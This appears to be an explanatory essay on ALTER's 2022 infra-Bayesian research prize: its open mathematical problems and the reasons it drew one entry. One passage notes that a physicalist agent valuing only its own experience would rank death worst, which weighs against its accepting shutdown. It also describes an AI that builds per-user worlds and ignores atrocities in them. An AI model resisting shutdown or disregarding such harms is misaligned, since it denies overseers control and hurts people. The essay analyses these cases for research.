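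| Experiences that occur | Loss according to the agent | Loss the theory effectively uses |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 10 |
| Red only | 10 | 10 |
| Green only | 0 | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

The right-hand column gives the highest loss among the outcomes in which at least those experiences occur. The agent would give something up to avoid the red room, but under the theory the red room and non-existence are equally bad.

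For an agent that cares only about its own experience, death is therefore the worst possible outcome and an extra copy of itself is never harmful. Kosoy and Appel note that this "weighs against getting the agent to shut down". For other agents, the destruction of everything is the worst outcome, and adding a separate world can never be bad, however much suffering it contains. Most people disagree. When a reader asked how the theory could model humans, who can easily imagine outcomes worse than death, Kosoy began her answer with "I don't know". In a later review of the article, she called this the strongest objection to the formalism and said that every solution she knew required accepting a strange philosophical conclusion.

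The article lists four possible responses, in rough order of plausibility. First, humans may not be perfect physicalists, since they had no evolutionary reason to be. Second, the formalism may be wrong. Third, an agent can never be certain that death is the end, so a preference for death over suffering might really be a belief about what comes afterwards. Fourth, perhaps people should accept the odd conclusions. The third response preserves the theory by attributing beliefs about an afterlife to people who sincerely deny having them, which makes it hard to accept as an account of human values.

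Kosoy and Appel also ask how much harm an AI would do if it learned a person's values and applied them under this restriction. They argue that it would usually do nearly what the person wanted, and would go wrong mainly when choosing between destruction and something worse, a choice it would face only after much else had failed. A footnote describes a more worrying case, in which an AI serving several users might create a separate world for each. Alice's world might include atrocities that Bob abhors, and the AI would not count them against the plan.

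In April 2025 Ogren, who is married to Kosoy and credits her with the mathematics, published a version without the restriction. It keeps only the possibilities in which as little is running as the agent's beliefs allow, then adds back the ones that consistency requires. This "conservative" bridge transform implies that a program is not running if the physical world would look the same whatever the program did. An agent can then prefer that a computation never happen, and an agent with several copies no longer has to judge its situation by the best-off copy alone.

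The conservative transform gives up one of the properties that made the original definition attractive, which is that learning something should only eliminate possibilities. Suppose the world has only one possible physical state and the agent knows nothing about a program's output. The transform then implies that the program is not running. If the agent learns that the output is 1, the transform implies that the program is running, which is a possibility it had previously ruled out.

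Kosoy and Appel considered this kind of repair in the original article, but called it cheap and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. Nobody has yet shown whether they were right, because there is no learning theory for physicalist agents. Ogren calls this the biggest remaining hole in the theory. The repair therefore replaces an objection about values with an open question about learning. This is probably progress, since mathematicians can work on the learning question.

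### A score for intelligence

Definition 1.6 of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* is the basis of the first prize topic. It measures how well an agent pursues a given goal by asking how often a randomly drawn policy would do at least as well:

g(G | ξ; ζ, L) = −log Pr_(π∼ξ)[L_pol(⌜G⌝, π, ζ) ≤ L_pol(⌜G⌝, G∗, ζ)].

Here G is the agent's program, ⌜G⌝ is its source code and G∗ is the policy it carries out. The goal is the loss function L, and ζ is a prior over physicalist hypotheses. L_pol is the worst-case expected loss of a policy, calculated with the bridge transform. The random policy π comes from a baseline distribution ξ. With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits. If half of all random policies do as well as the agent, it scores 1 bit, and if one in 1,024 does, it scores 10. An agent scores 0 if it does worse than every other policy or if its goal is equally satisfied whatever it does.

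The source code appears in the formula because some goals refer to the agent itself. For example, "maximise my own happiness" is a different goal for each agent, unlike "maximise Alice's happiness".

Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior for the baseline, so that it draws policies with short programs more often. This prevents agents with simple policies, such as thermostats, from scoring highly. If a 30-bit program can produce an agent's policy, the baseline draws that policy with a probability of at least roughly 2^−30, so the agent scores no more than about 30 bits for any goal.

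The same limit may apply to very capable agents. A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raised this about a closely related measure in that article. A program that searches through all possible plans can be short, even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to run, so an excellent planner might score poorly. Kosoy agreed that this was important. She regards the version that ignores computing time as a toy model, and expects a realistic measure to count both the length of a policy's program and the computation it needs.

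### Working backwards from behaviour to goals

The formula scores an agent against a given goal. To learn someone's values, an AI has to infer the goal from the person's behaviour. Choosing the goal at which the person scores highest is uninformative, because everyone is perfect at the goal of doing exactly what they do. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* cites Armstrong and Mindermann, who used this kind of argument to claim that nobody can infer goals from behaviour alone.

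Kosoy's answer is to count the complexity of the goal against it. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), by participants in a training programme for alignment researchers, spells out a simplified form of the calculation. Let *K*(*U*) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a goal *U*, and let *g*(*U*) be the person's score for it. If the prior probability of a goal halves with each bit of its description, and the likelihood of the person having it doubles with each bit of their score, then the probability of *U* is proportional to

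2^(*g*(*U*) − *K*(*U*)).

Suppose a woman crosses a city by making 20 left-or-right turns and ends up at the station. Of the 1,048,576 possible routes, 16 lead there. The baseline is a walker who tosses a coin at each turn. The description lengths are invented for illustration.

| Possible goal | Bits to describe it | Routes that do at least as well | Score in bits | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
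| Reach the station | 8 | 16 | 16 | 256 |
| Follow exactly this route | 20 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Go anywhere at all | 4 | 1,048,576 | 0 | 1/16 |

The goal of reaching the station gets over 99 per cent of the probability. The goal of following the exact route has a higher score, but its description has to list every turn.

The coin-tossing baseline would fail if she had turned left every time. The goal "always turn left" might take only 5 bits to describe, and she would still score 20 on it, giving it a weight of about 33,000. A simplicity prior fixes this because it would draw a walker who always turns left at least about once in 32 tries, so the score could not exceed 5. In general, the goal of copying a policy takes about as many bits to describe as the policy itself, so its weight is at most about 1. The definition therefore avoids the objection that every policy is perfect at being itself.

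The method can also allow for mistakes. Suppose the woman wants to reach the station quickly but takes a wrong turn, so that 64 routes would have got her there at least as soon. Her score for that goal is 14 bits. A goal that included the detour could raise the score to 20 at most, so it would be a better explanation only if the detour took fewer than 6 extra bits to describe. A random wrong turn would take more than that, so it would count as a mistake. But if she always stopped at the same bar against her better judgement, the habit might be simple enough to count as something she wanted. *Finding Goals in the World Model* suggests adjusting the balance between simplicity and intelligence by experiment, using simple agents whose goals are already known.

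Even an ideal observer may not be able to narrow an agent's goal down to one. The conjecture that a perfect agent's policy determines its goal failed because two goals that differ only in situations the agent never enters can produce the same policy. A reader gave the example of a Go program whose winning strategy would stay the same if one bizarre board position were worth −1.01 instead of −1. This matters for value learning because an AI acting for a person will have options that the person never had. The simplicity prior helps by giving little weight to goals with arbitrary exceptions, but it is an assumption about people that their behaviour cannot confirm.

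### A formal model of value learning

An AI has to find a person before it can apply the formula to them. In a physicalist version, it would first use the bridge transform to work out which programs the world is running. It would then score them, identify the one that is its user, and infer and adopt that user's goal. Physicalist goals are about which programs run, so a person and an AI can have the same goal even though one has eyes and the other has cameras. Kosoy's proposal along these lines, first called PreDCA and later Physicalist Superimitation, narrows the search for the user by considering only agents who helped cause the AI to exist.

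*Finding Goals in the World Model* replaces the physicalist machinery with a trained model of the world. The researchers implemented a simple example for a Cartesian agent with very few possible policies, goals and environments. They did not know, even in principle, how to identify all the programs running inside a neural network's model of the world, or how to swap one policy for another in that model and see what would change. One of them wrote that he now understood much more of the motivation for infra-Bayesian physicalism, which solves this problem in theory.

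They also worried that the method might find the wrong agent, because evolution or a chess program might score higher than a human and have a simpler goal. Humans might also score poorly on the goals they would endorse. The method would then find a simpler goal that they would reject. The three authors thought it more likely that humans pursue their real values fairly well, but said this needed testing.

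### What was still unproved

When the prize opened in September 2022, there were no regret bounds for physicalist agents, so nobody had shown that such an agent could learn anything. Kosoy and Appel regarded their rule about real memories as tentative, since only one result supported it, and hoped that regret bounds would confirm it. They suggested starting with the case where an experiment that requires little of the agent reveals the true hypothesis. They had not yet defined a natural simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses, although both the intelligence score and the comparison with AIXI require one.

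They expected that agents could achieve arbitrarily high scores but had not proved it. No agent can achieve an infinite score; such an agent would have been a physicalist counterpart of AIXI. The formula does not apply to agents that no computer can run, and extending it in the obvious way gives a circular definition that may have no solution. For value learning, they still needed to let the agent be uncertain about its own loss function. They also could not yet express goals such as making diamonds when the underlying physics involves chance.

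Any of these questions was eligible for the prize. In her review of the article, Kosoy said she had spent most of the following year on regret bounds for infra-Bayesian bandits and had made little progress on the open problems in physicalism. One interested reader said others had not taken up these problems because people meet "a giant wall of math" before they have any intuition for the subject.

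The article's last open problem was that the real universe is quantum-mechanical. A quantum system does not have an ordinary probability distribution over physical states, so Definition 1.1 does not directly apply to it. Kosoy and Appel thought a natural extension might also settle how to interpret quantum mechanics, a question physicists have disagreed about for a century. Gergely Szucs's *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024) outlined such an interpretation in terms of which computations a quantum world runs. Kosoy had posed the problem to him, contributed several of the main ideas and mentored him. His article came out after the contest closed, and he described the underlying framework as "still somewhat tentative".

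## The open questions on logic, computation and games

The other four prize topics were infra-Bayesian logic, infra-Bayesian Turing reinforcement learning, learning in population games, and the connection between superrationality and thermodynamic equilibria. None of them required physicalism. Kosoy had already stated conjectures for some of them, but for others an entrant would first have had to work out what to prove.

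### Hypotheses as logical constraints

The natural way to describe an incomplete model is to state a constraint, such as "every even bit is 0". Infra-Bayesian logic is Kosoy's language for such constraints. Each sentence stands for a convex set of distributions. "A and B" stands for the distributions in both sets, and "A or B" for the smallest convex set containing both. A implies B if every distribution in A is also in B.

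An agent with incomplete models can learn one regularity about doors and another about temperature, then use both at once. An ordinary Bayesian can't join hypotheses with "and" in this way, because each of its hypotheses is a complete distribution, and no distribution equals two different ones.

In this logic, "C and (A or B)" can differ from "(C and A) or (C and B)", although the two are equivalent in classical logic. For example, let A be the claim that a coin lands heads with probability 0.2, B the claim that the probability is 0.8, and C the claim that it is 0.5. The set of allowed probabilities must be convex, so "A or B" allows every probability from 0.2 to 0.8, and "C and (A or B)" is equivalent to C. But C is incompatible with A and with B, so "(C and A) or (C and B)" is a contradiction.

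A researcher can use the logic in reinforcement learning by adding one symbol for the initial state and one for the effect of each action. A list of axioms about these symbols describes an environment in as much or as little detail as the researcher likes. A prior that favours short lists would give an infra-Bayesian counterpart of AIXI, whose hypotheses could be simple even when the world is not. Kosoy also wanted the axioms to allow abbreviations, because removing them can make a hypothesis exponentially longer. For example, thirty abbreviations, each standing for two copies of the one before, can replace over a billion symbols.

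The version best suited to this purpose lets predicates apply to other predicates, but its definition is incomplete. Every operation in it must be continuous, and "and" is not. Two claims that both put a coin's chance of heads at exactly 0.5 are compatible, but if one of them changes to 0.5001, no distribution satisfies both. *Infra-Bayesian logic*, a later article from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, investigated several possible repairs and found none that worked. A first-order version is fully defined, but *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls it less natural for reinforcement learning.

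A sound definition of the full logic, with theorems about it, could plausibly have won the prize, as could a result on how hard it is to check whether a list of axioms is consistent. In classical propositional logic, this check is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. Kosoy conjectured, with some evidence but no proof, that a fast algorithm exists for the propositional version of her logic when every constraint is an exact linear equation between probabilities.

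### An agent with a computer

In Turing reinforcement learning, the agent acts on the world and also has a second set of actions and observations, which let it run any program on its own computer and see the output. It can therefore learn about mathematics by experiment, and its beliefs about the world can depend on its beliefs about programs.

Suppose someone shows the agent chess endgames and rewards it for correctly saying within a second whether White can win. A short program that searches every line of play would give the right answer but take an hour. A huge table of positions would give the same answer immediately. The agent can learn from a few examples that the search program predicts the rewards. Learning the table from rewards would take far more examples, because an agent that follows Occam's razor gives such a long hypothesis almost no prior probability. But between games the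 agent can run the search on many positions, learn that the table agrees with it, and then use the table in play.

Kosoy thought a theorem could capture this by showing that an agent needs experience of the world in proportion to the complexity of its physical hypothesis (here, that payments follow the search program), and experience with computation in proportion to the complexity of its mathematical hypothesis (that the table matches the search). A regret bound with a separate term for each would have been a strong entry.

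The agent can never have a complete and correct model of its computer. Such a model would have to determine whether every program stops and what it outputs, which no algorithm can do. Realizability therefore fails even if the outside world is simple. This is why infra-Bayesianism is used here. A statement such as "these two programs always agree" can be true and useful without specifying what any other program does.

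The setting might also help with traps. Running a program rarely does irreversible harm, so the agent can experiment freely on its computer even when it can't in the world. One of its hypotheses can be that the world is a random draw from a prior like AIXI's. As it learns more about what programs do, it can plan better under that prior. The agent could still die before it has learned enough, and Kosoy's argument assumes that it survives.

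Logical inductors address a similar problem, but their guarantees concern beliefs about mathematical statements, whereas Kosoy wanted guarantees about reward. Logical inductors also learn from a fixed sequence of theorems, which she expected to be astronomically inefficient. An agent that chooses which programs to run could learn faster.

In April 2023 Kosoy suggested starting with a known result about automata, simple machines with finitely many states. A learner can identify an unknown automaton efficiently if it can test inputs and get a counterexample whenever it proposes the wrong machine. An agent with a computer can run the tests itself, and its own wrong predictions can serve as counterexamples. Nobody had yet turned this into a planning algorithm. In a 2024 update, ALTER mentioned work by MATS scholars on the running time of deterministic string machines. Kosoy had suggested these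 machines as a language for hypotheses about computations. The work is a building block for the theory, but reaching a regret bound will take further work.

### Two players outside each other's priors

Alice and Bob repeatedly play matching pennies. Each shows heads or tails, and Alice wins if their choices match, while Bob wins if they differ. Each thinks the other is tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and considers every bias equally likely. Each makes the choice most likely to win, and shows heads when both choices are equally likely to win.

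Neither Alice nor Bob is actually tossing a coin. Bob shows heads once, then tails five times, heads nine times and tails thirteen times, and the runs keep getting longer. After 14 rounds Alice has seen nine heads and five tails, so she gives heads a probability of 0.625 on the next round, although Bob is certain to show it. She never learns to predict him because her prior only includes hypotheses in which he tosses a possibly biased coin. Adding his pattern to her prior would not solve the problem, because she would then play differently, and so would he.

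More powerful players have the same difficulty. Suppose Alice considers every program that chooses a move within a second. Weighing all of them takes her much longer than a second, so if Bob does the same, her strategy is not among the programs he considers. Raising the limit for both doesn't help. If each tried to simulate the other exactly, the simulations would never end.

This is the grain-of-truth problem. The name comes from a theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. If each player's prior gives some weight to what will actually happen, the players learn to predict one another and their play approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. *Fixed points in mortal population games*, by a MATS participant in Kosoy's group, reviews how demanding this condition on the priors is. John Nachbar showed, roughly, that if the set of strategies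 is rich enough, not every player can both predict their opponents and play the best response to their own beliefs.

One known solution gives the players a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. But many such oracles exist, and all the players must use the same one. Kosoy objects that this in effect requires somebody to have designed the agents together.

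An infra-Bayesian Alice could instead have hypotheses about part of Bob's behaviour, such as "Bob never changes his choice twice in a row". These can be true even if Bob is too complicated for her to model. She can also include the hypothesis that Bob may do anything, which is always true. In matching pennies, her policy with the best worst-case result under that hypothesis is to toss a fair coin, which wins half the rounds on average. If Bob does the same, they are in a Nash equilibrium. Kosoy regards games like this, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, as straightforward for agents that can randomise and have suitable hypotheses.

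Most games are not like this. Suppose two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get 2 | You get 0 |
| **You defect** | You get 3 | You get 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting always earns 1 more, but two defectors get 1 each when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. A player who assumes only that the other may do anything will always defect. Such a player needs to know only the payoffs, so the guarantee of 1 per round is little evidence of learning.

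### Games in large populations

ALTER's topic was *population games*, in which players from large populations meet in random groups each round and almost never face the same opponent twice. Threats and promises therefore have little effect, so ordinary game theory is more likely to apply.

*Fixed points in mortal population games* analyses the "mortal" version, in which each player has a small chance of dying after every round and a newcomer with no memories takes its place. If the chance is 1 per cent, 1 per cent of a settled population are newcomers, and about 37 per cent have survived at least 100 rounds. The article proves that any learning rules have at least one steady state, where the mix of experiences in each population stays the same from round to round. A player in a steady state always faces the same distribution of opponents' moves, so even a very simple learner eventually finds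 the best response. As lifetimes grow longer, steady states therefore approach Nash equilibria.

The theorem does not show that a population ever reaches a steady state. The article left open whether one does, and whether every Nash equilibrium corresponds to a steady state. The theorem is also not evidence for infra-Bayesianism, because ordinary Bayesian learners can have the property it requires. A convincing answer to ALTER's question about the grain-of-truth problem might have shown that infra-Bayesian populations reach a steady state under conditions where Bayesian ones keep cycling.

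Ordinary Bayesian methods have meanwhile improved. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) proves that agents using posterior sampling approach approximate Nash equilibria in any computable multi-agent environment, even one they don't know in advance. A computer can't run these agents exactly but can approximate them as closely as desired. This result makes it harder to show that incomplete models have an advantage over ordinary Bayesian methods.

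### Thermodynamic equilibria

A Nash equilibrium can be worse for every player than some other outcome, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Douglas Hofstadter proposed *superrationality* as an alternative. A player who knows that the other reasons the same way expects them both to reach the same decision, and so cooperates. It is less clear what superrational players should do when their options or payoffs differ.

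Kosoy (2015), in *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, tried to derive such behaviour from an equilibrium in which players make mistakes. In a thermodynamic equilibrium, player *i* chooses action *a* with probability

*μ*ᵢ(*a*) = exp(*E*[*u*ᵢ(*a*)] / *T*ᵢ) / *Z*ᵢ.

Here *E*[*u*ᵢ(*a*)] is the expected payoff of *a* when the others play their equilibrium strategies, and *Z*ᵢ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the same form as the formula physicists use for particles at temperature *T*. The player chooses almost at random when *T* is high and nearly always takes the best action when *T* is low. An equilibrium at *zero temperature* is a limit of these equilibria as every *T* falls to zero, and every finite game has at least one.

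In a single prisoner's dilemma this doesn't produce cooperation. Defecting always earns 1 more, so the chance of cooperating is 1/(1 + e^(1/*T*)), where *T* is the temperature. That is 27 per cent at a temperature of 1 and 0.7 per cent at 0.2, and it approaches zero as the temperature does.

Kosoy therefore considered players who can read each other's programs. It is then a Nash equilibrium for both players to use a program that cooperates only with copies of itself, but also for both to use one that always defects. She believed that zero temperature rules out the second equilibrium, because other programs do just as well against a defector and better against any other opponent. However, it does not rule out a program that cooperates with its copies only one time in eight. Two of these earn 1.125 each, and each would punish the other for trying to do better.

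Her solution limits how far such threats can go. At the first level, a strategy is a rule for replying to the other player's move, with a little randomness. The players keep replying to one another, and their payoffs are the long-run averages. Kosoy believed that the only zero-temperature equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate whenever the other player does and to forgive a defection with a tiny probability. If that probability is 1 in 1,024, two players who follow this rule always end up cooperating and get 2 each. A player who always defects against it gets about 1.002.

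This depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator were 5, players who took turns exploiting each other would average 2.5, and Kosoy said that the forgiving rule would no longer be an equilibrium. She also left open whether higher levels always lead to *Pareto-efficient* outcomes, where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Paul Christiano asked whether her equilibrium differed from "proper equilibrium", an existing concept in game theory. She thought it plausible that the two were the same at zero temperature. An entrant would have wanted to settle that first, since known results about proper equilibrium might then have answered some of the questions.

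### How a little randomness can produce cooperation

In 2023 Kosoy proposed a version for repeated games, where players remember the last move but cannot read programs. A small calculation shows the idea. Suppose two players repeat the same prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.99, and each either always defects or plays "tit-for-tat", which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Their discounted average payoffs are:

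| | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 1.02 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.99 | 2 |

Against constant defection, tit-for-tat loses only the first round, so it scores just 0.01 less than defecting throughout. That difference has little effect at a temperature of 0.1, and the thermodynamic reply to constant defection is tit-for-tat 47.5 per cent of the time. Against an opponent who plays that mix of the two strategies, tit-for-tat scores much better than constant defection, and the reply is tit-for-tat 99 per cent of the time. In the only equilibrium, players choose constant defection about once in 18,000 times.

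At a temperature of 0.001, by contrast, a loss of 0.01 is large enough that there is an equilibrium in which players choose tit-for-tat only about once in 21,000 times. The temperature must be low compared with the gains from cooperation but high compared with the loss from one wasted opening move.

Kosoy's own example allows eight strategies, one for each combination of an opening move and a reply to each possible previous move. They include unconditional cooperation, which does as well as tit-for-tat among cooperators but is easy to exploit. Cooperation therefore needs a lower temperature than in the two-strategy game. She argues that the probability of cooperating forever still tends to 1 in the right limit. She conjectures more generally that in any repeated game where strategies are finite-state machines with enough states, every such equilibrium approaches Pareto efficiency. She left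 open whether the number of states needs a fixed limit and whether the conjecture extends to games whose state changes during play.

### Learning to cooperate by haggling

*Infra-Bayesian haggling*, written by a MATS scholar from an idea and a draft of Kosoy's, offers another route to cooperation. Each player has a finite list of partial hypotheses about the others and follows a simple procedure:

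1. Discard every hypothesis that experience has contradicted.
2. Of those left, find the ones that would guarantee the highest payoff, and draw one at random according to the prior.
3. Follow the best policy for that hypothesis until something contradicts it, then start again.

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players begin with the optimistic hypothesis that the other will cooperate while they defect, for a payoff of 3. This soon fails for both, and they lower the payoff they demand in stages. When both demands are near 2, they try "password" hypotheses, such as "if I play this sequence of moves, the other will cooperate for as long as I do". If they finish their passwords at the same time, both cooperate, and neither has any reason to stop.

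The players' priors can differ and need not include each other's full strategies. The article proves that if a hypothesis on a player's list is true, the player's average payoff eventually reaches at least what that hypothesis guarantees. This is a learning result, but the guaranteed payoff may be very low. If the only true hypothesis is that the other player may do anything, the guaranteed payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is 1.

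The article's more interesting claims are conjectures. It argues that two players will usually end up near a Pareto-efficient outcome, because there are exponentially many passwords and far fewer ways for the players to be out of sync. One exception is a player with few ambitious hypotheses, who may give up too soon and settle for mutual defection. The proofs also exclude hypotheses with definite probabilities and opponents who never forgive a defection, because a player must be able to recover from a failed demand.

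With three players, haggling can fail even when everyone is equally stubborn. In one of the article's examples, Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. They get what they ask for if the requests are 3, 3 and 1, in that order, or 1, 1 and 3. If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get it and Charlie gets nothing. With any other combination, nobody gets anything. If all three start at 3 and lower their demands together, Alice and Bob settle at 2 each, though everyone would have preferred 3, 3 and 1.

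### What an entrant had to choose between

The wording of the topics gave entrants very different amounts to work with.

| Topic | What ALTER invited | Existing definitions | A result that might have won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian logic | Study it "in general" and apply it to reinforcement learning | Complete for simple versions, with a gap in the fullest one | A definition that closes the gap, with theorems about it |
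| Turing reinforcement learning | Study its "theoretical properties" | The set-up, but no agreed standard of success | A regret bound with separate costs for physical and mathematical learning |
| Population games | Find out how far infra-Bayesianism helps | The game and its steady states | Convergence for infra-Bayesian learners where Bayesian ones fail |
| Superrationality | Study "the conjectures" | The equilibrium and the games where players read programs | A proof or counterexample for Pareto efficiency |

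The open question about superrationality was the most precise. A game theorist could start with the 2015 article, needed no infra-Bayesianism, and could test the claims on small games. But the claims were informal statements of belief with details left open, and proving only the prisoner's dilemma case might not have been difficult enough to win. Population games were a good second choice for someone who knew dynamical systems. The question of whether steady states attract nearby populations is precise, but the judges might not have learned much about infra-Bayesianism from an answer for one simple learning rule.

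The other two topics gave entrants more freedom but also more risk. Someone working on Turing reinforcement learning had to decide what the agent should achieve before proving that it could, then persuade the judges that this was the right target. In infra-Bayesian logic, an entrant could work for months on sensible attempts at a repair and have nothing that met the rules, because a list of failed attempts was neither a difficult theorem nor a new definition. A proof that no repair of a certain kind is possible could have qualified. Entrants on either topic had good reason to send Kosoy a proposal before doing the mathematics.

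## One submission and no award

The contest received "exactly one submission, which was judged insufficient to merit the prize," according to a comment on ALTER's announcement. While the contest was still open, a reader had asked in the comments where to find existing submissions. The reply said that there were none yet but that any would probably appear in a "prize claims" section, and it included a link. After the contest ended, another comment asked whether it was correct that nobody had entered, as seemed to be the case from the link, and the comment about the single submission was the reply.

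The person asking had evidently found nothing in the prize-claims section, so it seems nobody had listed the entry there. Entries had to be LessWrong posts or arXiv papers, so the work may well be public, but its readers would not necessarily know that someone had submitted it for the prize.

The exchange does not include the entry's author, its topic or the reasons it won no award, and the scores were private under the rules. Kosoy may have rejected the entry herself at the first stage, or the four judges may have given it a total score below 12. These would be quite different results for a contest meant to find researchers.

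One rejected entry is therefore weak evidence of how strict the judges were. The low number of entries is easier to investigate, because several of the possible causes should have left some trace.

### Where the announcement appeared

Kosoy posted the announcement on the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong, and ALTER posted a copy on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum on 18 September 2022. About three months later, the EA Forum copy had 38 points and no comments. It competed with several other contests posted there that autumn, including one for ideas on measuring the safety of machine learning systems. Nine days after the announcement, someone linked to it in a comment on a newsletter's compilation of prizes. ALTER's end-of-year update linked to it in January 2023, as did Kosoy's overview of the agenda in April.

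People who already followed alignment research could therefore find the prize fairly easily, and an interest list for the agenda eventually had over 100 names on it. But all these places have much the same readers. A complexity theorist who had never visited LessWrong would probably not have heard about a $50,000 prize for work on finite-state policies. The topics on traps and superrationality needed no infra-Bayesianism, so the people best prepared to work on them were mostly academics in other fields, who were also the least likely to see the announcement.

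*AI safety prizes* (OscarD, 2026) lists publicity among the conditions for a successful prize, since a prize that also brings a reputation can attract much more effort than the money alone would. Austin, a commenter on that essay, thinks people who like prizes underestimate "deal flow", the supply of good entrants. He includes publicity in this, along with pursuing potential entrants, making it easier to take part, giving fast feedback and inviting expressions of interest. ALTER offered something close to the last two, because Kosoy was willing to comment on research proposals. The announcement and its comments don't show whether she or anyone else asked particular mathematicians to enter.

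Limited publicity is a good explanation for the absence of outsiders. It doesn't explain why the people who did read the announcement stayed away.

### A long deadline and a high bar

One of those readers, who understood what the prize was for, wrote that the contest sounded exciting but added, "Sadly, I'm far from good enough to make any sort of meaningful contributions here." This is the most direct evidence that the difficulty of the work put people off.

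This is only one comment, and the reader may have been right. A contest for advanced mathematics is supposed to discourage people who can't do the mathematics. It would matter more if the contest also discouraged people who could have done the work after some preparation, but they had less reason to comment.

Another reader praised ALTER for announcing the contest more than a year before the deadline. Other contests had closed by the time this reader had heard of them and become interested. Short notice is therefore unlikely to explain the low turnout overall, since someone who already knew reinforcement learning theory had plenty of time to learn one topic and try to prove something.

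The contest was open for about 54 weeks. A mathematics graduate new to infra-Bayesianism, with a job and ten hours a week to spare, would have had about 540 hours, or between three and four months of full-time work. In that time they would have had to learn the theory from articles that Kosoy and Appel no longer recommend to beginners, choose a problem, solve it and write up the proof. The clearest explanation of why the problems mattered came out more than halfway through the contest.

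The preparation required probably explains most of the missing entries on physicalism, logic and Turing reinforcement learning, but it is a weaker explanation for superrationality and traps. If the one entry was about superrationality or traps, that would be slight evidence that the background needed for the other topics kept people away.

### What an entrant stood to lose

Entrants also had to consider what they would have left if they didn't win. If someone gives up paid work to prepare an entry that is worth nothing to them unless it wins, their chance of winning must be at least their lost earnings divided by 50,000 dollars for them to break even on average. ALTER's job advertisement listed a salary of 60,000 to 180,000 dollars a year, which gives a rough idea of what such a person could earn.

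| Full-time work on the entry | Earnings lost at $60,000 a year | Chance of winning needed | Earnings lost at $180,000 a year | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $5,000 | 10% | $15,000 | 30% |
| 3 months | $15,000 | 30% | $45,000 | 90% |
| 6 months | $30,000 | 60% | $90,000 | Cannot break even |
| 12 months | $60,000 | Cannot break even | $180,000 | Cannot break even |

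Co-authors had to share the money. Two people who each spent three months on an entry at the lower salary would have needed a 60 per cent chance of winning to break even. Few people could have been that confident when they knew the panel's standard only from four examples. The possibility of a job made winning somewhat more attractive.

OscarD makes the general point that people who could do the work may be unable to support themselves while doing it, or too risk-averse to try. OscarD suggests combining prizes with advance funding, and paying for partial results or promising failures if the researchers share them. ALTER couldn't combine prizes with advance funding, because its rules made anyone it supported ineligible. For example, a student who received 5,000 dollars from ALTER to spend a month on the grain-of-truth problem could not have entered the result.

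OscarD also advises organisers to run prizes through a reputable body with very little risk of bankruptcy. ALTER had money frozen after FTX collapsed two months into the contest. Some potential entrants may have wondered whether the 50,000 dollars was safe, though nobody raised this in the comments.

The calculation in the table applies mainly to people outside universities. A doctoral student already writing a thesis on reinforcement learning with irreversible mistakes could have entered a chapter and lost almost nothing, since ALTER accepted work that was also submitted to academic venues. If the all-or-nothing award had been the only obstacle, some students like this should have entered, but at most one did. Either there were very few of them, or they had not heard of the prize, or their work did not fit the topics.

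### Working without a supervisor or an established co-author

ALTER promised no mentorship, so anyone who needed a supervisor to find a manageable problem would have struggled. Kosoy supplied the starting point for both Szucs's work on quantum mechanics and the article on haggling. Both authors could contribute to the theory with help, so some people who did not enter may have been able to as well.

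This is suggestive, but mentored researchers often have other advantages, such as a place in a training programme and colleagues working on similar problems. They had also been selected, so it is hard to say how much of their success came from the mentoring.

The number of people who sent Kosoy a research proposal would be more informative, but it does not appear in ALTER's announcement or the comments. If ten people sent proposals and only one finished an entry, the main difficulty was carrying out the research. If nobody sent one, people were giving up before that stage, and more generous feedback on proposals would not have helped.

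A supervisor normally helps a newcomer decide what is worth proving, so loosely stated topics would have made the lack of supervision harder to cope with. A list of exact conjectures could have replaced some of that guidance. But the topics varied considerably in precision, and even the most precise one did not attract a group of entrants.

The eligibility rules must also have reduced the number of good entries. They excluded the people best prepared to prove new theorems about infra-Bayesianism, who were Kosoy, Appel and those ALTER was already paying, including its first hire. This did not defeat the purpose of the contest, though, because ALTER did not need to recruit people who already worked on the agenda. Its approach roughly matched OscarD's recommendation to offer a prize when nobody can predict the winner and to fund the best candidate directly when the choice is obvious.

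The rule disqualified any entry with even one ineligible author, so newcomers also couldn't enter work they had written with any of these people. Joint work with someone established is a common way into a difficult field, and one of the more natural ways for a newcomer to produce a substantial theorem. Appel had come to write much of infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy this way.

### The prize behind the original agenda

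Kosoy had herself won money from the AI Alignment Prize, which accepted work on alignment in general, for the essay that launched the learning-theoretic agenda. The first round, between 3 November and 31 December 2017, drew over 40 entries. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano wrote in *AI alignment prize winners and next round* that this was much more than they had dared to hope for, and they raised the total award from a planned 5,000 dollars to 15,000, divided among six winners. The third round, in 2018, had 12 participants, and Kosoy received 7,500 dollars for her essay.

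She later said that without the prize she would probably have written the essay much later or not at all. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems, but thought an essay would suit this contest. Looking back, she thought writing it had been the right decision whether or not it won.

An earlier prize helped start the agenda by getting its author to write down ideas she already had. ALTER's 2022 prize required a substantial theorem or definition, so that kind of contribution would not have qualified.

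The other winner in the third round had worked on whitelisting, an idea for stopping an AI from causing unwanted side effects. The winner thought of the core idea within an hour of reading about the problem, then spent perhaps five to ten hours a week on it over a few months while taking courses and doing unrelated research on molecule design. Someone with a good idea about side effects could write a competitive entry in their spare time, which would have been much harder for anyone starting on infra-Bayesian physicalism.

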